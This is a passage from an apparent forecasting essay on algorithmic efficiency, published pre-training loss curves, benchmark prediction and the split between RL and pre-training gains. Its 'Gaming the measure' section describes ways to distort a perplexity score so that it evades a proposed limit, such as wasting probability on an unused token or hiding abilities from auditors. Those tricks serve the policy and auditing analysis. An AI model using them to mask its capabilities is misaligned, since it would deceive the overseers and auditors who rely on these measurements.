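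This makes a single yearly rate misleading. Suppose developers switch to mixture-of-experts transformers and then change only the amount of compute, which grows at the historical 4.1× a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the developers' efficiency rises 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but doesn't rise at all relative to an ordinary transformer, which they assume needs twice as much compute at every scale. The 63% is a by-product of scaling, because each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage over the LSTM by about 2.2. If compute grew only 2.05× a year, the measured progress would drop to 28% a year, and with constant compute it would stop.

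Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes a similar comparison with figures from an earlier version of the paper. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 when measured at compute levels that grew over the period, and 155-fold when measured at a fixed 10^18 FLOP. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the original switch to transformers.

The exact numbers are doubtful. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, and extrapolating the curves across about five orders of magnitude turns a small error in slope into a large error at the far end. The constant factor of two for mixtures of experts may also be wrong. Forethought cites two studies that estimate it at 7× for 10^22 FLOP and 20× for 10^20 FLOP, and both found that it grows with compute.

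Scale-dependence doesn't explain all recent progress. Ho notes that capabilities have lately improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependence does. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train also supports this view.

Scale also affects which improvements researchers can find. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes tests on a model with 165 million parameters. Three improvements that work at any size gave a combined gain of about 3.5×. Multi-query attention, which saves memory in large models, gave no gain in training. A developer without enough compute to test ideas on larger models could easily have rejected it.

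### Choosing a rate

The estimates differ largely because they measure different things:

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, with public data and recipes | 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known changes, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training loss | 2.8× (1.5–64×) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Benchmark scores at the frontier | 6× (1–50×) |
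| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's guess) | All training, including post-training | 10× (2–50×) |
| Scher | Catching up with earlier models | 16× or 57× |

A reasonable central rate for projecting pre-training at the frontier is 3× a year, and a fast one is 6×. The lowest estimates miss private data and most of the gains that appear only at scale, while the highest include gains from imitating existing models. Ho's 10× suits a forecast of finished models, but it already includes post-training, so adding a separate allowance would count those gains twice. All of these rates come from years when people did most of the research, and they could rise if AI speeds up its own development.

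Forecasts can also easily double count improvements in chip utilisation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that part of this may come from engineering that raises utilisation. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. They have made the run 1.5 times as fast, but a forecast that assumes constant utilisation has already counted that gain as growth in compute.

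### Combining compute and efficiency

If training compute grows by a factor g each year and efficiency by a factor e, effective compute grows by g × e, and the time to reach a target is

years = ln(target) / ln(g × e)

At the 5× yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI estimates, a thousandfold rise takes 2.6 years if efficiency grows 3× a year (15× combined) and 2.0 years if it grows 6× (30× combined). The table adds other combinations:

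| Growth in training compute | Efficiency 1.6× | Efficiency 3× | Efficiency 6× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× (largest runs) | 3.3 years | 2.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 2.5× (half as fast) | 5.0 years | 3.4 years | 2.6 years |
| 1.6× (best models since GPT-4) | 7.3 years | 4.4 years | 3.1 years |
| None | 14.7 years | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

A slowdown in compute growth delays the forecast date less when efficiency improves faster. Halving compute growth from 5× to 2.5× a year adds 0.9 years if efficiency improves 3× a year, but only half a year if it improves 6×.

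The table treats growth in compute and growth in efficiency as independent, but they aren't if some efficiency improvements depend on scale. If all of the 3× yearly gain in efficiency came from such improvements while compute grew 5× a year, efficiency would be proportional to compute raised to the power ln 3 / ln 5, or 0.68. Slowing compute growth to 2.5× a year would then slow efficiency growth to 2.5^0.68, or 1.9×, a year. Effective compute would grow 4.7× a year instead of 7.5×, and the thousandfold rise would take 4.5 years instead of 3.4. If only half of the efficiency gain (on a log scale) depended on scale, the rise would take 3.9 years.

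## Using pre-training loss to check progress

Pre-training loss should fall as compute and efficiency grow, so forecasters who can see the loss can check whether these inputs still produce better base models. The closed laboratories rarely shared it until late 2026, when OpenAI and then Anthropic each published a loss curve for its models. The curves are evidence on whether pre-training had reached its limit, which people had debated since 2024.

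### The plateau debate

Sutskever made the remark about peak data in a December 2024 conference talk, where he predicted the end of pre-training as people knew it. GPT-4.5 was poorly received about two months later, which seemed to confirm his prediction. Developers turned to reasoning models trained with RL, which improved quickly without much extra pre-training.

Raschka argued throughout 2025 that pre-training was still improving and had only become boring compared with RL. Neither he nor those who disagreed had the figures to settle the question, because they were judging finished products. The base model's loss is a better test of pre-training progress, since developers measure it before RL begins.

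### OpenAI's curve

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal OpenAI model. The test text is a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of training. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the main values and the abilities that Pachocki links to them, and the values match those in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The third column below converts each loss into the geometric mean probability that the model gave to the true next token.

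| Model | Loss | Probability of the true token | What came with it, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Usable step-by-step reasoning, the starting point for reasoning models |
| Current models | below 0.80 | above 45% | Large jumps in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
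| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Small differences in loss per token compound over a passage. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 is 0.15 per token, which adds up to 15 over 100 tokens of code, so the newer model gives the true passage a probability e^15, or about three million, times as high as GPT-4 does. Some of that gain surely comes from trivia such as variable names and formatting.

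Pachocki's strongest evidence that the loss matters comes from mathematics. Soon after OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76 on the loss scale, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in pre-training research as soon as 2027. The loss scale can also still measure progress after models reach the top score on benchmarks.

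The link between loss and ability is much looser than the table suggests. Pachocki matched abilities to losses after the fact, using a handful of models, and says he doesn't know what the next range will bring. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing that GPT-4.5 had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, a 2026 model that benefited from at least another year of post-training research. Yet GPT-5.5 can do much more than GPT-4.5 could. A low loss may make an ability possible, but it isn't enough to produce it.

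The same comparison makes GPT-4.5 weaker evidence for a plateau. OpenAI's main line of models took about a year to match GPT-4.5's loss. Pre-training at a larger scale had produced a better predictor, even though the product disappointed.

### A flat stretch and a steep one

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's data. Cotra and Denain put the break in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes the unreleased model.

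The ratio is less certain than either slope. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The early slope is close to zero, so small changes to it move the ratio a lot. The early slope also averages two different periods. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.08, about as much as METR's early line falls in three and a half years. The loss then changed little for nearly three years, as Mowshowitz noted, with GPT-4.5 the only interruption. A second steep decline begins with GPT-5.3.

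On OpenAI's own figures, then, the pessimists of 2024 and 2025 were describing something real. Their mistake was to treat it as permanent.

Even the flat stretch doesn't show that pre-training methods stopped improving. Suppose methods get three times as efficient each year. A developer can use the same compute and get a lower loss, or use a third of the compute and get the same loss. On a chart of loss against date, the second choice looks like stagnation. OpenAI chose to cut compute at least once, if Epoch AI is right that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would distinguish the two cases, but OpenAI hasn't published the compute figures.

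A forecast depends heavily on the choice of slope. OpenAI's level in November 2026 is assumed here to be 0.76. The middle row uses the average rate of decline since GPT-4, which is a fall of 0.15 in about 3.7 years.

| Rate of fall per year | Reaches 0.70 | Reaches 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 (METR, before the break) | mid-2029 | mid-2030 |
| 0.041 (average since GPT-4) | spring 2028 | autumn 2028 |
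| 0.156 (METR, after the break) | April 2027 | May 2027 |

OpenAI's unreleased model already has a noticeably lower pre-training loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the slowest row is probably too slow. The fastest row extends a trend based on nine months of data.

### Why the loss began to fall faster

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong thread, offers a mundane explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for about two years before it produced a model code-named Spud in about March 2026, close to METR's break. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of improvements found at an ordinary pace, and used chips it had accumulated in the meantime. The timing also fits. gw estimates that five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually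 put the largest runs at three to four months, so there was room for another scale-up or two, perhaps overlapping.

gw thinks METR should have included this account in its analysis, and calls it the null hypothesis to beat. That seems right. The rival possibility is that research itself has got faster, perhaps because AI now does some of it. The two make different predictions. A backlog runs out, so if gw is right the slope should ease within the next few models, back towards something like the middle row of the table. If research has sped up for good, the slope should hold or steepen. Nobody can tell them apart from the points published so far, because both predict a steep fall in 2026.

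### Could the curve be an artefact?

Mowshowitz reports several doubts about the measurement, including one about the tokeniser. OpenAI changed it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for the change. If the new tokeniser cut the test code into 5% fewer tokens (an invented figure), the loss per token would rise from 0.91 to 0.96 for a model that predicted the code just as well as before. That rise would cancel more than two years of improvement at METR's early rate, so the flat stretch could hide some real progress. But this change came in 2024, so it can't have caused the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokeniser again.

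OpenAI also admits that it held out only a small amount of text. Because every model is tested on the same text, most of the error from happening to pick easy or hard text cancels out when one compares models. The comparison would still be biased if newer training data tended to resemble the held-out code more closely.

The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a broader version of this worry. Developers now emphasize code more in training, so a test made of code could show a steep gain that a test on other text wouldn't. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) had already pointed out that a single held-out set mixes many kinds of language, and they built a benchmark that scores 546 of them separately. A fall of 0.05 in average loss could be a fall of 0.05 on every kind of text, or a fall of 0.5 on a tenth of the text and no change on the rest.

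Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence against Ord's explanation. Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on three mixes of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous), all newer than the models' training data. The losses on the three mixes rose and fell closely together, although losses on single datasets sometimes didn't follow the pattern. So code is probably not a badly distorted test in general, but OpenAI's small private set could still be one. OpenAI could answer this question by publishing the same curve for ordinary prose.

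Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact. The mathematical results lend some support to that view, since something about the 2026 models clearly changed. However, post-training also improved.

### Anthropic's curve

Twelve days after OpenAI published its loss curve, Kaplan published Anthropic's in response. Both curves fall over time, but their shapes differ. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The contrast arises partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

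This is the best evidence available on the plateau, because it shows that Anthropic never had one. A general limit on pre-training would have held back both companies. The evidence also supports gw's explanation for most of OpenAI's sudden drop, since Anthropic hadn't fallen behind and so had less to catch up on. A cause common to both companies might still explain the milder acceleration at Anthropic, but that acceleration may be too slight to be sure of.

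Only the shapes can be compared. The two companies measured different text, and their tokenisers cut text differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Take a file of 1,000 bytes on which two models have exactly the same total loss, 228, and suppose that the second model's tokeniser produces 30% more tokens:

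| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 300 | 390 |
| Loss per token | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Loss per byte | 0.228 | 0.228 |

The second model appears to be beyond Pachocki's next range, even though it predicts the file no better than the first. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead of tokens removes the problem, as long as both models are tested on the same file. Several OpenAI employees responded to this criticism by saying that the adjustment isn't hard. But nobody has published adjusted losses for the two companies' models, so a forecaster can't use the curves to tell which company has the better base model.

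### When loss and capability part ways

Progress in OpenAI's loss and in its products' abilities sped up at different times. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) notes that the best ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, and that the change came almost entirely from OpenAI. This was in the middle of the flat stretch in OpenAI's loss. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places the acceleration at roughly the time reasoning models and RL took off. The clearest case is GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but ECI scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

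In 2026, by contrast, the loss fell steeply, but METR found no matching break in either the ECI or its own capability index. A forecaster watching only the loss would have missed the 2024 acceleration and then expected one in 2026 that the indices don't show.

METR researchers offered a possible reason in a research note on 5 December 2026, which Techkoll describes as less reviewed than METR's full reports. Models also differ in how much they gain from using more output tokens to reason for longer. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores without changing the loss, and the two indices don't limit output tokens. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in this skill up to 2025 and mainly in pre-training since.

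An older result from Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits the idea. Progress sped up on three of four measures of capability around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on the fourth, which is based on a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because RL training hadn't focused on that kind of task.

A weakness of METR's idea is that it needs a coincidence. For total progress to stay on its old trend, gains from longer reasoning must have slowed in 2026 by about as much as gains from pre-training rose. The capability indices may instead be too coarse to show a speedup. If the ECI frontier had doubled its pace of 16.6 points a year for nine months, it would have gained an extra 12 points, which would be hard to miss. But a pace only a quarter faster would have added 3 points, and Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Gemini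 3 Pro alone is 7 points wide. It would help to test the models built on each base model with a small, fixed limit on output tokens, because the 2026 break should appear in those results if METR is right.

Ivanov's data gives a rough idea of how much progress the loss leaves out. The 19 models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted

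ECI score = a + b × loss + c × release date

after adjusting the loss for tokenisers. The term c is the yearly gain among models with equally good base models, and it came to 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models gained 13.3 points a year over the period. Dividing one by the other gives 52%, so about half of the progress came from something other than a lower loss, presumably post-training and longer reasoning for the most part. The fit explains 90% of the variation in scores. Still, 19 models over 18 months isn't much to separate loss from date when both moved in the same direction, and Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over to closed models.

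### The unknown floor

Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows how low the loss on this code can go, and scaling laws describe only the part of the loss above that floor. The table below shows the growth in effective compute that each fall in loss would represent. It uses invented floors and the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.178, which comes from general text and may be wrong for code.

| Assumed floor | From 0.91 (GPT-4) to 0.76 | From 0.76 to 0.70 |
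|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8× | 1.6× |
| 0.40 | 7× | 2.8× |
| 0.60 | 41× | 14× |
| 0.65 | 130× | 84× |

If the floor on loss were zero, OpenAI's base models would have gained less in three and a half years than the usual estimates of efficiency gains predict for one year. If the floor were 0.65, they would have gained 130-fold, and reducing the loss by another 0.06 would take nearly another 130-fold gain.

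If efficiency grew 3× a year and training compute 1.6× a year, as in the best models since GPT-4, effective compute would have risen about 300-fold between GPT-4 and November 2026. If that increase lowered the loss by only 0.15, the floor would have to be about 0.68, at the bottom of the range that Pachocki expects OpenAI to enter next. Either reaching that range takes an extremely large amount of compute, or OpenAI's base models gained much less than those rates imply. The long flat stretch makes the second more likely. A straight line through past losses would eventually pass through the floor, so it can't stay accurate for long.

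### Gaming the measure

Nobody had much reason to distort these figures before late 2026, but that would change if a rule depended on them. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to the first Z in the test text.

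A less crude trick would be to train a model to put half its probability, at every step, on a token that never occurs. Every true token would then get half the probability it otherwise would, which adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the loss. A model with a loss of 0.68 without the trick would score 1.37 with it, far worse than GPT-3.5. Blocking the unused token when the model runs would restore its full ability.

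An auditor with access to the model would catch either of these. It would be harder to catch changes that a developer might also make for honest reasons, such as a new tokeniser, a training objective other than predicting the next token, or training data that happens to worsen the score on the test text. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little more to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. A company that wanted to look advanced could distort the score in the other direction even more easily, by training on text similar to the test.

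### Loss as a basis for shared limits

Pachocki proposes limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Each would hold until developers reached a stated milestone, such as a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic warns that a limit on pre-training would push laboratories to get more out of RL, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. On the first objection, if Ivanov's estimate holds for closed models, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, share both concerns. They think today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also think unused improvements would accumulate under the limit, and that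 someone could steal them or apply them all at once if the limit ended. They would still adopt the proposal, with a neutral third party to judge compliance, because they think a delay is worth having even if some faster progress follows it. They would like the proposal much better if it also limited research into more efficient pre-training.

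## Going from pre-training to what a finished model can do

Even an exact forecast of next year's pre-training loss would not be enough to predict what a model with that loss could do. The loss is an average, so it doesn't show which skills have improved, and post-training changes the finished model's abilities without changing that loss.

### Predicting a benchmark score

Scores on a benchmark start near the level of guessing and stop at or just below 100%, so forecasters usually fit an S-shaped curve:

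score = floor + (ceiling − floor) × σ(a + b × log₁₀ C)

Here C is training compute, a and b are fitted constants, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1.

Suppose a developer tests two small models on a four-option multiple-choice exam, where guessing scores 25%. The model trained with 10^22 FLOP scores 31% and the one trained with 10^23 scores 43% (these scores are invented). These scores are 0.08 and 0.24 of the way from 25% to 100%. If p is this fraction, the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are −2.44 and −1.15, so ten times the compute adds 1.29. If another tenfold increase adds the same amount, the log-odds reach 0.14, which corresponds to a fraction of 0.53 and a score of 65%. The second column below continues the curve.

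| Training compute (FLOP) | Curve fitted to compute | Same, if the second model had scored 40% | Curve fitted to loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| 10^23 | 43% | 40% | 43% |
| 10^24 | 65% | 56% | 57% |
| 10^25 | 85% | 76% | 68% |
| 10^26 | 95% | 89% | 74% |

A three-point difference in one small model's score moves the forecast for 10^25 FLOP by about ten points. Chance alone could produce a difference of that size on a test of a few hundred questions.

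The last column uses loss in place of log₁₀ C, with losses from the refitted Chinchilla formula. Forecasters like this two-step method because loss already reflects overtraining and better data, which a compute figure misses. But the two curves pass through the same two data points and end up 21 percentage points apart. Under the refit, loss can't fall below 1.817 however much compute the developer adds, and at that loss the curve gives a score of 85%. Real fits use many more models, which reduces the noise, but they still have to assume a shape beyond the data. Ho and colleagues note that forecasting is especially hard before models reach the steep part of the S-curve.

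### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

By 2022, researchers had noticed that larger models had some abilities that small models seemed to lack completely, with little gradual improvement in between. A standard example was arithmetic with several digits. If abilities really appear that suddenly, no curve fitted to small models can predict them.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring rule often creates the jump. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if the whole answer is right. If a task has k steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently, it completes the task with probability p^k. In the next table, each tenfold increase in compute halves the error rate per step (an invented rate):

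| Compute, relative to the smallest model | One step right | Ten steps all right | Thirty steps all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.6% | 0.00002% |
| 10 | 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 78% | 47% |

Success on single steps improves steadily, while success on the thirty-step task stays near zero for two orders of magnitude and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with a measure that gives partial credit, the sudden improvement became gradual.

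Forecasters can therefore score single steps, or give a small model thousands of attempts, since a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time will usually score zero on a 200-question test. The jump still matters, because people who want the whole task done get nothing from partial credit, and for them the ability does arrive quickly. The date also depends on the number of steps. In this example, tripling the steps raises the compute needed for a 50% success rate by about one and a half orders of magnitude. The reply explains only jumps that disappear under a finer measure, so some abilities may really arrive abruptly.

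### The best score after post-training

Both methods so far don't separate the effect of pre-training from that of post-training, which can be done well or badly on the same base model. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore asked what the best attainable score is for a given amount of pre-training compute. They used about 5,000 existing test results for open-weight models and evaluated about 2,400 more models themselves, on six benchmarks.

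For each benchmark, they fitted an S-curve that 98% of models should fall below. They did not use the highest score because a single odd result could set it. The fitting penalises a model above the curve 49 times as much as one equally far below, so about 2% of models end up above it. They then split the models into four periods up to March 2025, fitted the curve on one period and checked it on the next.

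| Benchmark | Best attainable score at 10^24 FLOP | Did the boundary hold? |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% | Moved somewhat, early on |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 70% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro (exam knowledge) | 56% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 (hard competition problems) | 54% | No, it kept rising |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 54% | Yes |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% | Yes |

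"Yes" means that the share of newer models under the old curve was within two percentage points of 98%. Models released up to March 2026 also mostly stayed under the old curves, with maths again the main exception.

On MMLU-Pro, base models already score close to the boundary for finished models, so post-training can add little. They fall far short of it on maths and following instructions. Base models' scores also often drop as compute rises, while the boundary rises fairly steadily. Compute is therefore a better predictor of how well a model can score after post-training than of how well it scores before.

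Zhang and colleagues also estimated the best score for a 13-billion-parameter model at the start and end of their data. It rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The maths gain seems to conflict with their finding that the maths boundary rose mainly at high compute, but overtraining may explain it. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens, as many as Qwen3 used, takes 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so a small model can still take a lot of compute to train.

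The stability test is not very demanding. It looks only one period ahead and only at amounts of compute that both periods cover, so it doesn't test predictions for larger runs. The S-curve missed the 98% target by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The maths result is more reliable, because a boundary that moves within months is clearly not stable.

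### How Epoch AI builds the ECI

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks with the same S-curve, using capability in place of compute. Ho and colleagues describe the formula behind it:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has one capability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. Software fits these values to all known scores at once. Two models tested on different benchmarks can then be compared through other models tested on both.

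On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1 per point, a model with an ECI of 128.8 should score 25%, and a model with an ECI of 147.1 should score 67%. On a second hypothetical benchmark with the same slope but a difficulty of 170, the same two models should score 2% and 9%.

The scale is arbitrary, because the predictions stay the same if you add a constant to every capability and difficulty, or multiply them all by a positive constant and divide the slopes by it. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. So a score of 150 doesn't mean 15% more capability than 130, and no number on the scale marks human level. But gaps between scores are meaningful, because the formula turns a gap, such as the 20 points between those two models, into expected scores on any benchmark in the index.

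A single score also doesn't show where a model is unusually strong or weak. Claude models do better than the index predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Ho and colleagues think their estimates of the newest benchmarks' difficulty are too high, because few models do well on them yet. Still, a single score can summarise a good deal of a model's performance. Zhang and colleagues found that three factors explain about 95% of the variation across their six benchmarks, and that only the largest factor clearly rises with pre-training compute.

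### Fourteen points a year, or six

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning. The end points are consistent with these rates, as reasoning models went from 136.6 (o1-mini) to 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) in 21 months, and the others from 126.2 (GPT-4) to 137.6 (GPT-4.5) in just under two years. Ivanov gives Epoch AI's frontier trend as 16.6 points a year, so the rate depends on the models and dates.

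The scores don't support crediting pre-training with the 6 points and RL with the other 8. Models without reasoning gained only 3 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and then 11 a year up to GPT-4.5. In an alternative fit by Epoch AI, the frontier sped up from about 8 to 15 points a year in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. Something besides reasoning models was already helping, but the releases are too few and their error ranges too wide to show what.

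The speed-up may also be narrower than the index suggests. Of the four measures that Epoch AI tested, the three that sped up focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where software can check answers and RL works best. Epoch AI found no speed-up on the fourth, WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that gives models five attempts, but the test could have missed one because there is only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

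### GPT-4o and o3

Comparing models with the same pre-training loss is the clearest way to separate the effects of the two kinds of training. GPT-4o and o3 score 128.8 and 147.1 in Epoch AI's ECI table, a gap of 18 points. Lorica gives their scores as 127 and 149, a gap of 22. By either set of figures, OpenAI gained in eleven months what models without reasoning would have gained in about three years.

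GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 are a second pair, if Mowshowitz is right that their losses are about equal. GPT-4.5 also shows what a better base model could do with little RL.

| Comparison | Pre-training loss | ECI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o3 | About the same | 128.8 to 147.1 | 18 |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.5 | About the same | 137.6 to 158.7 | 21 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | Lower | 128.8 to 137.6 | 9 |

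On these figures, post-training and longer reasoning were worth about twice as much as OpenAI's largest known improvement in pre-training up to early 2025. Epoch AI guesses that the reasoning training for o1, o3's predecessor, took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. That training raised the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 48% to 77%, and on MATH Level 5 from 50% to 95%.

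These comparisons aren't controlled experiments. Nobody outside OpenAI knows for certain that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and Epoch AI considers it debatable whether reasoning training is the only difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The later models also benefited from other improvements in post-training. Reasoning models write many more tokens before they answer, so part of the gain comes from extra computation that users pay for every time they run the model.

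### Does RL add ability or draw it out?

Pachocki thinks other methods mostly harness what pre-training produced, which implies that RL draws out abilities the base model already has. The best-known evidence for this is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which gave base models and their RL-trained versions many attempts at each problem. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the base models solved more problems.

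An invented example with two problems shows how that can happen. The base model solves the first problem in 2% of attempts and the second in 0.5%. RL raises the first rate to 60% and lowers the second to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 1.25% to 30%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model has a 99% chance of solving the first problem at least once and a 72% chance of solving the second, an average of 86%. The RL-trained model can't average more than 50%, because it never solves the second problem.

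*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite on some tasks. A small model trained with RL for much longer, and on a wider range of problems, solved some problems that its base model couldn't solve in any number of attempts. The gains were largest on tasks where the base model had been weakest. So Yue and colleagues' result may be partly due to short training on a narrow set of problems.

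RL with pass-or-fail grades also gives a model far less information per token than pre-training does. According to Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a token of pre-training text provides at most about 16 bits, and less as the model learns to predict it. At a loss of 0.76, it provides about 1.1 bits, so 10,000 tokens of text carry roughly 11,000 bits. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit, even if the attempt took 10,000 tokens. RL therefore looks like a poor way to teach a model facts, which fits the small gap between base and finished models on MMLU-Pro. But most of those 11,000 bits concern wording, while the one bit concerns whether the answer was right, so the comparison doesn't settle how much RL can teach about reasoning.

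For long tasks, the two readings differ little. A base model that gets each of 100 steps right 90% of the time completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts. If RL raises the rate to 99%, the model completes it 37% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but in practice only the finished model can do the whole task. For forecasting, which reading is correct matters less than whether the base model succeeds often enough for RL to reinforce its successes.

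### Can RL gains continue without better base models?

OpenAI's models kept improving for at least 15 months while their pre-training loss stayed nearly flat. Their ECI scores rose from 135.8 for o1-preview in September 2024 to 153.3 for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, or 14 points a year, the same as the frontier trend. nostalgebraist adds that Anthropic's best scores also began rising about twice as fast, but only in late 2025, and suggests that Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale RL later.

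The gains came from growth in RL compute that will be hard to sustain. OpenAI used about ten times more training compute for o3's RL than before, and found that performance still improved with compute, as it had in pre-training. But RL compute can't keep growing that fast once it rivals the rest of training, and in 2025 Epoch AI expected its growth to slow to about 4× a year at that point. If each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points, slowing from 1,000× a year (tenfold every four months) to 4× would cut the yearly gain from RL compute by four fifths.

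The ECI hadn't shown such a slowdown by mid-2026. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, OpenAI's scores rose at about 15 points a year. But OpenAI's pre-training loss was falling steeply by then, so better base models may have made up for slower gains from RL. Better RL methods could have done the same. In Ivanov's open-weight data, about half of the progress came without a lower loss. This suggests that RL alone can sustain progress for a year or two while its compute catches up, and that a forecast beyond that has to assume better base models or give a specific reason to expect RL to become more efficient.

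### Which trend to use

The right trend depends on whether post-training has much left to add and on whether software can grade the work.

| Capability | Trend to use |
|---|---|
| Factual and exam knowledge | Best attainable score against pre-training compute |
| Mathematics and programming with checkable answers | ECI trend since reasoning models, 14 points a year |
| Work that software can't easily grade | A range of 6 to 14 points a year |
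| Short tasks with few attempts and no tools | The benchmark's own trend, with no speed-up assumed |
| Long tasks with many steps | Success per step, or the time horizon (the length of task a model can complete) |

The choice of growth rate can make a large difference even one year ahead. Claude Fable 5, with an ECI of 162.5 in June 2026, would have an expected score of 32% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and a slope of 0.1. By June 2027, the expected score would be 66% if ECI rises by 14 points a year and 46% if it rises by 6.

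## Forecasting from the compute that human-level AI might need

To forecast a date from trends in compute and efficiency, a forecaster must also estimate how much compute is enough. The oldest method is to estimate how much compute it would take to train human-level AI, then find the year when a developer could afford it. Three models from 2020 to 2023 use this method, with median dates of 2052, 2029 and 2043.

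### Six biological anchors

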